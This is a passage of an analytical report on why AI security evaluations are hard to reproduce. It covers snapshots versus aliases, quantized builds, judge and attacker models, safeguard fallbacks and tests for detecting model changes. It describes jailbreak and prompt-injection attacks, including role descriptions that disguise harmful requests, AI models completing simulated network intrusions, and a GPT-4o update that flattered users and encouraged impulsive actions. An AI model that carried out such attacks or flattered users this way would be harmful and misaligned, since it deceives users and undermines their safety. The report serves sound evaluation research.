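The second model found half as many hateful posts as the first and raised far fewer false alarms. It seems to have applied a narrower definition of hate, as did GPT-4.1. For example, the oldest snapshot classified a crude insult to an unvaccinated person as hate against a group, while GPT-4.1 classified it as merely toxic because it did not incite violence or hatred. A moderator who wants to miss as few hateful posts as possible would prefer the first model, while one who worries about wrongly deleting posts might prefer the second. Evertz and colleagues think a better prompt could probably shift the threshold, so the difference in results doesn't show that the later models were unable to do the task.

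These are also probably not three versions of one model. OpenAI offers GPT-4.1 as a separate model, and Evertz and colleagues list gpt-4-0125-preview under GPT-4 Turbo in the secret-key game, so only one of the three is a snapshot of plain GPT-4. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much an update changes a model, but it does show what can happen when one team reports using "GPT-4" and a second team has to guess which of several products that was.

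### The same precision, different builds

Researchers often quantize downloadable models to fit them on ordinary hardware. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 at 4 bits. Evertz and colleagues played the secret-key game with three small Llama models, both unquantized and at six levels of quantization. For two of the models, they compared the packages offered with the program Ollama to files from TheBloke, an account that publishes quantized copies of popular models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The table gives the attack success rates.

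| Precision | CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | Llama 2 7B, Ollama | Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-bit | 69.52% | 67.35% | 1.61% | 13.88% | 32.33% |
| 3-bit | 40.95% | 70.41% | 8.05% | 17.35% | 22.59% |
| 4-bit | 15.49% | 58.16% | 4.02% | 29.59% | 16.87% |
| 5-bit | 18.61% | 62.24% | 6.04% | 25.51% | 18.37% |
| 6-bit | 15.69% | 61.22% | 6.64% | 7.24% | 11.35% |
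| 8-bit | 14.29% | 63.27% | 5.73% | 6.64% | 10.04% |
| Not quantized | 18.21% | 19.39% | 6.14% | 11.22% | 21.18% |

Evertz and colleagues observe that models at 2 and 3 bits appear more vulnerable. The CodeLlama packages from Ollama fit this pattern well, as does Llama 3.1 at 2 bits, but Llama 2 does not. Its Ollama package had its lowest rate at 2 bits, and TheBloke's files were most vulnerable at 4. A low rate at 2 bits doesn't necessarily mean the model is more secure, because a badly damaged model may fail to produce any coherent answer, with or without the key.

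Precision also can't easily explain the gaps between builds. At 8 bits, attacks on CodeLlama succeeded 14% of the time with Ollama's package and 63% with TheBloke's, although the two unquantized builds had almost the same rate. Rounding to 8 bits usually changes a model's behaviour very little, but to explain this gap it would have had to change one build greatly and the other not at all. More likely causes are differences in how the software formatted the prompts, in the exact variant of CodeLlama or in the program that loaded the files. This is an inference, because the experiment did not vary these factors separately. The paper's appendix doesn't settle the question, because it lists Llama 2 7B twice and omits CodeLlama, apparently by mistake, and gives one Ollama identifier per model for all seven levels of precision.

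Some of the runs may also have been smaller than the 1,000 attempts per configuration that the paper reports. All seven of TheBloke's CodeLlama rates and four of the seven for Llama 2 match a whole number of successes in 98 attempts (57 of 98, for example, is 58.16%), which would be very unlikely with 1,000 attempts. If there were only 98, the largest gaps would still be real. At 4 bits, the two CodeLlama builds would differ by 43 points, give or take 10. The agreement between the unquantized builds would be less certain, with a margin of about 8 points either way.

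"CodeLlama 7B, 8-bit" doesn't describe a downloaded model precisely enough, because two teams could both report it truthfully and still disagree about whether most attacks succeed.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

A version change can also alter how well a model attacks. In the first tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts but did not complete Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that includes industrial control systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint with the same public name completed the corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

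Two equally capable checkpoints could easily produce the doubled success rate. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.37 for 3 and 6 successes in ten attempts each, and the newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes to bring it below 0.05. For Cooling Tower, the p-value is about 0.21 if the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts. AISI would need about 42 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. It allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which explains why it made only ten.

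Other tests also suggest that results depend on the model version. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and treats the "early" and "April" versions of Mythos Preview as separate models. The early version scored very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was two to three months ahead of the trend for AI models. The April version was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. However, not all the benchmarks covered both versions. Epoch AI took its CTI-REALM score from the early version and its ExploitBench score from the April one, so part of the comparison depends on the statistical model used to build the index.

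Both versions were called Mythos Preview, which confused the public debate. Some commentators argued that the model was no better than GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, they weren't necessarily wrong, because some published scores came from the early version. Anthropic gave the April version to the companies in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software. If AISI's first tests used the early version, as Epoch AI's account suggests, they underestimated the model those companies received.

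Tests done before release often cover a different version of the model from the one customers get, because the evaluator needs the model early to publish in time and the developer keeps training it. AISI warns that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. A report on an unreleased model should therefore identify the checkpoint, and someone should repeat at least a few of the tests on the released version.

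### Prompts, sampling and effort

Two teams with the same weights can still use different configurations. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the best-practice guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists settings that evaluators should document, including the sampling parameters, the reasoning effort, the company serving the model and the safeguards. The guide doesn't measure how much each setting matters, and the available measurements come from studies with different models and attacks, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable.

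The system prompt can reduce the success of one attack and increase that of another. For example, a defence called RPO adds a specially tuned safety text to the prompt. Hong and colleagues tested it on five downloadable models with 20 attacks. It reduced the success rates of two attacks, GPTFUZZER and IFSJ, by about 36 points each, so a team that tested it only against GPTFUZZER would have recommended it. But it raised the success rates of four others by 15 to 26 points, and the average success rate across all attacks rose from 37.9% to 41.2%. In 17.7% of cases, an answer that had been harmless without the safety text became harmful with it.

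A chat template is easier to overlook. Chat models learn from text in which special markers separate the system prompt, the user's message and the model's answer, and the serving software has to put the same markers in the same places. If it uses the wrong template, the model may fail to distinguish its instructions from the attacker's text, which matters a great deal in a prompt-injection test. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists template errors, quantization, software bugs and changes by the provider as reasons a model may run in a degraded state, but gives no figure for their effect. It advises evaluators to run a small set of questions first and compare the scores with the developer's. That should catch a badly broken setup, but a template error that only weakens resistance to attacks could leave those scores unchanged.

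Sampling settings matter most when an attacker can try repeatedly. Before the software picks the next token, it divides each token's raw score zᵢ by the temperature T and converts the results into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Suppose that a model can start its answer only by refusing or complying, and that refusing has a score 3 points higher. The model then complies 4.7% of the time at a temperature of 1, 18% at 2 and practically never at 0.1. In 50 attempts at a temperature of 1, it has a 91% chance of complying at least once. Real answers involve many more choices, but Chouldechova and colleagues sampled Llama 2 repeatedly and showed that the effect can be large.

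Researchers use very different temperatures. Hong and colleagues set it to 0, while Evertz and colleagues used 0.1 in the secret-key game and 1.0 for hate speech. A low temperature makes results easier to repeat, but the evaluation can miss harmful answers that customers would sometimes get at the provider's default setting. According to the Network's guide, a hosted model's answers can vary even at zero because of how the provider groups requests.

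More reasoning effort can make a model better at both resisting attacks and carrying them out. In the prompt-injection competition of late 2025, the success rate of proven attacks on Kimi K2 was 5 points lower with thinking on. A higher limit on the total tokens a model may use can also make it better at attacking. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, using at most 2.5 million tokens per task, can complete cybersecurity tasks that would take a human expert 16 minutes, with 80% reliability. AISI keeps this limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, but acknowledges that it understates what they can do.

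The limit visibly affects the strongest models' results. Six tasks in AISI's collection would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt with the limit, and all six on every attempt without it. Without the limit, the latest models succeed at nearly everything, so AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. On the simulated networks, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens. Any claim that a model cannot carry out an attack therefore needs to specify the budget, since an attacker with more money may get further with the same weights.

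### Safeguards on and off

Switching safeguards on or off can change results more than most updates do, as Anthropic's browser tests with Mythos 5 showed. Developers test their own safeguards under conditions they choose, so independent measurements are useful even for simpler defences.

Hong and colleagues placed several defences around the models they tested. On six hosted models, a filter that replaces suspicious answers with a refusal cut the average attack success rate from 26.5% to 2.7%, but it also lowered accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 61 points, from 89%. SmoothLLM, which slightly alters the prompt several times and compares the answers, lowered accuracy by less than 3 points but reduced the success rate only to 22.8%. On the five downloadable models, PrimeGuard, which assesses the intent and risk of a request before the model answers it, came closest to blocking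 attacks while preserving accuracy. It reduced the success rate from 37.9% to 6.9% and lowered accuracy by 4 points, though scores on tests of following instructions fell by around 10 to 12 points.

Commercial providers don't use these research defences, so the figures can't show how much safer a particular product is than its weights alone. But "safeguards on" is too vague a description of a test setting, because it would cover both the filter and SmoothLLM, and attacks succeeded more than eight times as often with one as with the other. An evaluator also needs to report how a defence affects harmless tasks, since a system could get a perfect security score by refusing everything.

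### Attacker and judge models

The attack success rate can change even when the target model stays the same. Hong and colleagues showed this with ABJAttack, in which an assistant model writes a role description that conceals a harmful request. They kept Qwen3-8B as the target, used the same 100 requests and changed only the assistant. The attack succeeded 61% of the time with Vicuna-13B, 44% with GPT-4o mini, 42% with GPT-5.2 and 27% when Qwen3-8B wrote the descriptions itself.

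Vicuna did best even though it is the oldest of these models and far less capable than GPT-5.2. This is partly because it never refused to help. GPT-4o mini refused in 12% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 14%, and each refusal counted as a failed attack. On the requests they accepted, their success rates were 50% and 49%. An update that makes the attacker model refuse more often can therefore make the target look safer. If GPT-4o mini began to refuse half of the requests and stayed equally effective on the rest, the measured success rate would drop from 44% to 25%, with no change in the target.

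The assistants also succeeded on different requests. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 had only 18 successes in common, and 88 of the 100 requests succeeded with at least one of the four assistants. A team that repeats the attack with a different assistant may get a similar overall success rate but find a different set of weaknesses. Using several attacker models gives a better worst-case estimate than looking for the best one.

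The judge's settings can cause even larger differences. Hong and colleagues had the HarmBench judge, a model that decides whether an answer fits a described behaviour, label the stored answers from these attacks twice, with a different description each time. The judge counted between 3% and 18% of the answers as harmful, depending on the assistant, when the description was the original harmful request, and between 83% and 94% when it was the full attack prompt. The attack prompt disguises the request as a role description, so an answer can match the prompt without containing what the original request asked for. Readers of a paper that reported only "scored with HarmBench" could not tell which description the judge had used.

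A change of judge can also reverse a conclusion. With the study's main judge, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, RPO's safety text raised the measured rate of harmful answers by 3.2 points. With the HarmBench judge, the rate fell by 0.8 points, with an interval that included zero. With a simple check for refusal phrases, it fell by 2.0 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Depending on the judge, researchers could have reported that the defence was harmful, useless or slightly helpful. Refusal phrases are the weakest basis for a conclusion because an answer can begin with a warning and then give the harmful information.

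Many judges are hosted models, so they can change between two studies. Suppose that 10% of attacks on a target really succeed and that a judge recognises 90% of the successes. If it wrongly counts 5% of the failures as successes, the measured rate is 13.5%. If an update to the judge raises this error rate to 15%, the measured rate becomes 22.5%. A team that tested the target before and after the update would probably conclude that the target had become less secure.

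Google also periodically retrained Perspective API, a service that scores how toxic a text is. Many researchers used it as an automatic judge and continued to compare new scores with ones published years earlier. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used a recent version of the service to rescore the models on HELM, a widely used public benchmark, and the models' toxicity ranking changed. Researchers can do this only if they keep the original outputs. They can then score old and new results with the same judge, and have people label a sample to find out whether the judge has become better or only different.

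## Does a dated version name freeze a hosted model?

A dated version name usually freezes a hosted model's weights and little else. The provider can still change the filters, routing and serving software, which can determine whether an attack succeeds. The date itself does not guarantee frozen weights. Anthropic now gives its undated model names the same guarantee as its older dated ones, while OpenAI uses the word "snapshot" for a name that it switches to a different model every month or two.

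### What the providers promise

Anthropic makes the most explicit promise, stating in *Model IDs and versioning* that the model behind an ID stays constant for the lifetime of that ID. Before the 4.6 generation, the ID contains a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot. From 4.6 onwards, the ID has no date, and claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself the snapshot, so it always leads to the same weights. The two kinds of short name are easy to confuse, and alivedise, a developer blog on model migration, mistakenly lists claude-sonnet-4-6 among the names that providers silently update.

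The promise doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic. Anthropic may change these under an existing ID, and warns that this occasionally causes "minor differences in observable behavior". It also promises not to update an ID's "configuration", so it must mean something narrower by that word than this report does. These differences may be minor for most customers but significant for a security evaluator. Anthropic's own browser tests with Mythos 5 showed how much safeguards can change a result when the weights stay the same. Anthropic's earlier wording, in *The next generation of Claude Models*, was broader and described snapshots with the same date as identical on all platforms and unchanging.

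OpenAI's current wording is vaguer. Its *API Overview* warns customers to expect changes in behaviour between snapshots, and recommends that they use pinned versions and run their own evaluations. It doesn't specify which layers a pinned version fixes. A post in the developer forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model* appears to quote a stronger promise from OpenAI's documentation, that pinned models get no changes "that impact the outputs". Such a promise would also have to cover filters and serving software. In another thread, *Model comparison pages*, a developer disputes a similar assurance and accuses OpenAI of "stealth changes" to versioned models. Nobody has published measurements that would confirm this allegation.

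Providers vary in how long they take to point an alias to a new snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new snapshots of gpt-realtime-mini and three other audio models on December 15, 2025, but OpenAI didn't move the aliases to them until 29 days later, on January 13. It kept the older snapshots available under their dated names. In the thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a user complained that gpt-4o still didn't point to a snapshot that was six months old. Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a release, according to its *Models overview*. A reader who knows only the alias and the test date therefore can't reliably work out which snapshot was tested.

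According to the blog alivedise, Google also updates the models behind its aliases and gives two weeks' notice by email. This account is second-hand, and the same blog misclassified claude-sonnet-4-6, so evaluators should check the claim against Google's own notices.

Names containing "latest" give the least assurance that the model will stay the same. OpenAI introduced chat-latest on May 5, 2026, and had announced five further updates by November 24. The name first pointed to the Instant model used in ChatGPT, but since August it has pointed to the latest model available to paying subscribers, so the rule for choosing the model changed as well. OpenAI recommends other models for production use, and it can also withdraw a "latest" name altogether. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a June 2, 2026, announcement that chatgpt-image-latest would shut down on December 1.

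| Name | Kind | What stays fixed | What the provider can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | Dated snapshot | Weights | Router, safety classifiers, sampling logic |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | Undated snapshot | Weights | Router, safety classifiers, sampling logic |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | Alias | Version 4.5 | The snapshot and the layers around it |
| gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06 | Dated snapshot | The model version | Not specified |
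| gpt-realtime-mini | Alias | The model family | The snapshot and the layers around it |
| chat-latest | Alias that follows ChatGPT | Only the name | The model and the layers around it |
| gemini-2.5-flash | Alias, according to alivedise | The model family | The version, after two weeks' notice |

The form of a model's name no longer reliably shows whether it is a snapshot or an alias. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra under the undated name gpt-6-astra and didn't specify in the announcement which it is. An evaluator has to find out before testing.

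### Resolution, stability and bound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis define precisely what a name would have to do for a security claim to remain checkable. Let I be a set of identifiers, such as model names, and S the set of system configurations that matter for some type of security claim. In their definition, a configuration includes the weights as well as everything around them. A resolution is a mapping from names to configurations:

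r: I → S ∪ {⊥}

The symbol ⊥ means that the name leads to no system at all. With a hosted model, the result can also depend on the circumstances c of the request, such as the date, the region or the type of account, so it is written r(i; c). An identifier i is stable over a context C if every request in that context reaches the same configuration:

stable(r, i, C) holds if r(i; c) = s for every c in C, with the same s throughout

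A security claim about i, meant for use in context C, is bound if

stable(r, i, C) and r(i) ≠ ⊥

and otherwise it is unbound. The second condition is necessary because a name that leads nowhere for everyone counts as stable. An unbound claim can still be true of the system that the researchers tested, but later readers can't use the name to get back to that system.

Suppose that in March a team sends 100 disguised harmful requests to the hypothetical snapshot model-x-2026-03-01, and 30 of them succeed. The team wants anyone with an API account to be able to check the result until the end of the year, so that is the context C. In March, the name leads to the weights W behind a filter F₁. In May, the provider retrains the filter:

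r(i; March) = (W, F₁)
r(i; June) = (W, F₂)

A second team repeats the test in June and gets 4 successes. The same name referred to two different configurations within C, so the first team's claim about model-x-2026-03-01 was unbound. It's still true that 30 of the 100 attacks succeeded against (W, F₁), but the second team sees only the name and the two results, not the change of filter.

The first team could try narrowing the claim. If C covers only the week of the test, the claim is bound, but nobody can check it afterwards. The team could also restrict S to the weights, since the definition only requires configurations that matter for the claim. The name would then be stable, but every request passed through F₁, so the experiment didn't measure the weights alone. To support a claim about the weights, the team would need to run the model without the filter, which providers rarely let outsiders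 do.

The definitions don't settle whether every change in configuration makes a model name unstable. Stability requires the same configuration every time, but Ristea and Mavroudis describe a failure as reaching "materially different" configurations. They count hardware as part of the configuration if it may affect the behaviour under test, yet replacing one type of chip with another might not change any answer that matters. On a strict reading, hardly any hosted name is stable for long, while a looser reading requires someone to show first that a change mattered, which is difficult from outside the provider.

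### What OpenAI's fingerprints show

OpenAI's older Chat Completions API returns a short code called system_fingerprint with each answer. OpenAI says the code identifies the backend configuration that served the request, and advises developers to treat a new value as a sign of change. If one model always returned one code, evaluators could use it much as programmers use a commit hash.

Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March 11 and May 10, 2026, to test whether this works. They sent 11,600 requests to each of six model names, in batches of 100. Every request used the same prompt, random seed, account, and fixed US internet address, with the temperature set to 0, so any variation in the codes came from OpenAI's side.

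| Model name, fewest codes first | Kind of name | Distinct codes | Share of the commonest code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Dated snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Dated snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Dated snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Dated snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |

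If the codes have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, two randomly chosen calls have the same code with probability Σ pₖ², which can't exceed the largest share. Two calls would therefore match at most 18.8% of the time for the steadiest name, the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, and at most 7.2% of the time for gpt-4.1. An evaluator who recorded the code in March and got a different one in May would have learned almost nothing from the difference. This amply supports the researchers' conclusion that the field can't serve as a stable reference.

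The codes aren't random, though. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to the August version. The alias gpt-4.1 shared 156 codes with its dated snapshot. The codes that weren't shared don't prove that an alias sometimes pointed to a different snapshot, because rare codes can easily appear in one sample and not another.

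Ristea and Mavroudis also argue that the figures undermine the assumption that dated names lead to a consistent serving configuration. That conclusion depends on what the code represents, and OpenAI hasn't published its exact meaning. A new value might reflect new weights, a different software build, or another group of servers. Although the requests were identical, the study doesn't compare the answers returned with different codes. It also includes no security test, so it doesn't show that the weights changed or that any model became easier or harder to attack.

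The published totals also don't show whether OpenAI served one model through many configurations at once, replaced one configuration with the next over the two months, or did both. If it served many at once, even a single evaluation averages over several configurations, and a later team may get roughly the same mixture. If it replaced them over time, a later team tests systems that didn't exist during the original study. The number of codes within each batch of 100 would help to separate the two, but the paper doesn't give it.

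OpenAI has since deprecated the field, and its newer Responses API doesn't return it. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through that API, so evaluators who test prompt injection on Astra agents don't get even this unreliable code. They also can't set the temperature to 0, because Astra doesn't accept custom temperatures.

### Changes under an unchanged name

In April 2025, ChatGPT served at least three different systems under the name "GPT-4o" within a week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out an update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users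 got the old version back before paying users did, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). For part of Tuesday, the model a user reached therefore depended on their account type.

The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. OpenAI published no figures on whether the update also changed the model's resistance to jailbreaks.

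The effect on researchers depended on how they accessed the model. OpenAI mentions only ChatGPT, and Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that developers couldn't yet get the update through the API. Nothing suggests that the update reached the dated API snapshots or the gpt-4o alias. According to a post in the forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, that alias pointed to the August 2024 snapshot.

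It is uncertain whether the update reached chatgpt-4o-latest, a separate API alias. Willison (2025) recorded that OpenAI had applied ChatGPT's previous update to this alias in March. The Decoder reported in April that the alias still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model, which is hard to reconcile with Neowin's report. Ristea and Mavroudis write that the update invalidated earlier evaluations of GPT-4o's persona and reasoning, but the evidence doesn't support this for tests on dated snapshots.

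An attempt to fix one behaviour can also affect safety. In June 2025, OpenAI deployed a new o4-mini snapshot meant to improve answer length. It withdrew the snapshot less than a week later because automated monitoring had detected more content flags, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI doesn't specify what was flagged, so the incident shows that safety-related behaviour changed, but not that attacks became easier.

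Settings can change by accident, too. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT and unintentionally lowered a third, Extended. It restored Extended on February 4. A tester who selected "Extended" in December and again in late January would have recorded the same model and setting, but the model spent less time thinking in the second test. The Kimi K2 results suggested that thinking can affect how often injected instructions succeed.

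In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, three days after releasing them. The fault had impaired the models' understanding of images, and OpenAI advised customers who use image inputs to rerun their evaluations. It also affected tests of whether instructions hidden in screenshots could hijack the models. Such attacks may have failed in those three days because the models couldn't read the screenshots properly.

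Anthropic has disclosed a serving fault that was even harder to notice. According to alivedise, a miscompiled sampling algorithm affected answers only at certain batch sizes (the number of requests the hardware processes together), and callers couldn't see when this happened. Whether the fault affected an answer could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service. A guarantee of fixed weights doesn't rule out such faults. It isn't clear from this account how much the fault affected refusals or other security behaviour.

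Regulators can face the same difficulty as researchers. After reports in late December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, the European Commission opened proceedings. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it is still unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

### When another model answers

Some services pass a request to a different model when a safeguard triggers. Anthropic's apps do this by default when a filter blocks a request to Fable 5. Since October 2025, OpenAI has used GPT-5 Instant for parts of ChatGPT conversations that show signs of acute distress if the user selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning. A researcher testing how an older model responds to someone in crisis may therefore be measuring GPT-5 Instant. ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks.

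Heavy use can also trigger a switch. In March 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying ChatGPT users who reach their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Security tests often need hundreds of attempts, so a tester using the ChatGPT app could reach that limit partway through and collect the remaining answers from the smaller model.

A fallback changes what an attack success rate measures. Let q be the share of attempts that the safeguard blocks, a the success rate among attempts that reach the requested model, and f the success rate of the fallback model on the blocked ones. The success rate of the whole service is then

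ASR = (1 − q) × a + q × f

Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts and the safeguard blocks 60 of them. Of the 40 that reach the requested model, 4 succeed (a = 10%), and of the 60 that go to the fallback, 12 succeed (f = 20%). The success rate for the service as a whole is 16%. It would be 4% if the tester counted every block as a failure, or 10% if the tester excluded blocked attempts. Because the same 100 attempts can produce any of these three rates, a tester who reports only one has to explain how they treated blocks.

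Which figure to use depends on the claim. A company that wants to know what its employees could extract from the app needs the 16%, because harmful answers count whichever model wrote them. The 4% describes a service that refuses blocked requests and has no fallback. None of the figures shows how often the requested model would give harmful answers without its safeguard, because nobody saw its answers to the 60 blocked requests. The 10% is a particularly poor estimate of that rate, since a filter that works well blocks the most dangerous requests.

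The fallback model's version can also change. If the provider replaces it with one that resists more attacks, and f falls from 20% to 5%, the service's rate falls from 16% to 7% even though the requested model and the filter are the same. A stricter filter can raise the rate. If it blocks 80 attempts instead of 60, and a and f keep their original values, the rate rises from 16% to 18% because more attacks reach the more vulnerable model. In practice, a and f would probably change too, since the filter would pass a different mix of requests to each model. The harm may also fall while the rate rises, if the fallback is less capable and gives less useful answers.

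OpenAI runs background checks while a GPT-6 Astra agent works, and these can stop the conversation for review. By then, an injected instruction might already have made the agent send an email. Testers therefore need to check what the agent did before the stop rather than automatically count an interrupted run as a failed attack.

### Repairs that undo a finding

Providers have ordinary reasons to change a system that customers already use. OpenAI changed its serving software in February 2026 to make GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex about 40% faster, and reported that the weights were unchanged. Other updates fixed faults or adjusted the style of answers. Ristea and Mavroudis also cite capacity management and staged rollouts as reasons, and stress that such changes need not involve deception or negligence.

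Repairing safeguards creates a harder conflict with reproducibility. A team that finds a working jailbreak should normally tell the provider, and a responsible provider will then try to block it. If the repair works, nobody outside the provider can reproduce the finding. Freezing the old filter would keep the finding checkable but leave every customer exposed to a known attack, and reproducibility is a weak reason to do that. A provider could instead keep the old configuration running for a few approved researchers, though this would cost money and require access controls.

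An easier improvement would be for providers to publish a version number and date for each change to a filter, prompt or router, even if they keep the contents secret. The second team in the model-x example would then know that the filter had changed in May, but still couldn't test the old one. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to announce updates to the models in ChatGPT, including subtle ones. Anthropic names the layers that can change under a fixed ID, but doesn't promise on its versioning page to announce those changes. Without such a record, evaluators have to look for changes themselves by repeating tests and comparing the answers statistically, or rely on cryptographic attestation if the provider offers it.

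## How can an evaluator tell whether a hosted model has changed?

An evaluator checking whether a hosted model has changed may want to know whether the service runs the advertised model, whether it behaves as it did last month, or whether a change affects a security result. These questions can have different answers. For example, if a provider retrains the filter that blocks jailbreaks, an attack that used to work may now fail, even though the service still runs the advertised weights and answers ordinary questions as before. If the provider moves the model to new chips, the wording of many answers may change slightly without affecting how often each attack succeeds.

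### Rerunning a fixed set of attacks

The simplest check is to measure attack success directly by running a fixed set of attack prompts before the main tests, halfway through and at the end, with the same settings and judge. If the success rate changes by more than would be expected by chance, the service probably changed. This check detects changes in any layer that affects those attacks, including filters and system prompts, but it doesn't show which layer changed.

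The drawback is the number of attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂ at the 5% significance level, the evaluator needs, on each occasion, about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent attempts. For a rise from 5% to 10%, n is about 430. For a rise from 1% to 2%, it is about 2,300. Three rounds also allow three comparisons. Dividing the significance level by three, to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, raises the 430 to about 580.

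The small team that wanted to test email attacks on six models had a budget of 10,000 runs. Three rounds of 430 probes per model would use 7,740 of them. Three rounds of 100 probes per model would use only 1,800, but the team would then have an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it was large, such as a rise from 5% to about 17%.

Detecting a change takes fewer attempts if the evaluator uses attacks that succeed about half of the time. An update that raises a success rate from 5% to 10% roughly doubles the odds of success. The same change in odds would raise a 50% success rate to about 68%, and 115 attempts per round are enough to detect that. The evaluator has to pick these attacks in separate trial runs, because an attack that worked in five of ten trials may have been lucky. If those trials also served as the first round, its success rate could appear to fall later even if the model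 hadn't changed.

Repeated attempts at one prompt count as independent only if the answers vary at random. At a temperature of zero, ten repeats may give hardly more information than one. A model may also have changed even if two rounds of testing give the same success rate. If 5% of 430 attempts succeed in both rounds, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.9 to +2.9 percentage points.

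An evaluator who compares two defences should alternate between them instead of finishing one before starting the other. A change to the model partway through will then affect both, and the comparison may still be valid even if the evaluator never notices the change.

### Comparing whole answers

A success rate reduces each answer to a yes or no, whereas *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses the full text. The evaluator collects several answers to each of a fixed set of prompts, from both the service and a reference, and compares them. To test whether the service runs the model it claims, the evaluator runs the published weights as the reference. Answers from the same service at an earlier date can also be the reference, which tests whether the service has changed. Without the weights, only this second test is possible, unless the service is a reseller and the provider's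 own service can act as the reference.

The test needs a measure of similarity between two answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both answers have the same token, and call this count k. If y and y′ are two answers from the reference P, and z and z′ are two from the service Q, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 × E[k(y, z)]

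where E stands for the average over answers and prompts. If both sources write alike, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, and the MMD is zero. Suppose a model answers a prompt with one word, and refuses 80% of the time in March and 60% of the time in June. Two March answers match with probability 0.68, two June answers with probability 0.52, and one of each with probability 0.56. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

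Even if the model has not changed, two samples of its answers will rarely give an MMD of exactly zero, so the evaluator has to find out how large a value chance can produce. One way is to pool all the answers, shuffle them into two groups many times and recompute the MMD for each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as that of the original samples.

Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves. They prompted the models to continue 25 short Wikipedia excerpts in five languages, limited each continuation to 50 tokens, and collected an average of ten per prompt from each of the two models being compared. At the 5% significance level, the test detected quantized and watermarked versions with a median power of 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognize its own text.) It was much weaker at distinguishing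 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning more than half of the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when those examples were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia text. When one model replaced another entirely, the test detected the change every time, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (model services with their own address) where nine companies offered four Llama models. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's released weights. At the 5% significance level, the test would be expected to flag only one or two of 31 faithful endpoints by chance. Some of the eleven were further from Meta's weights than a different language model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

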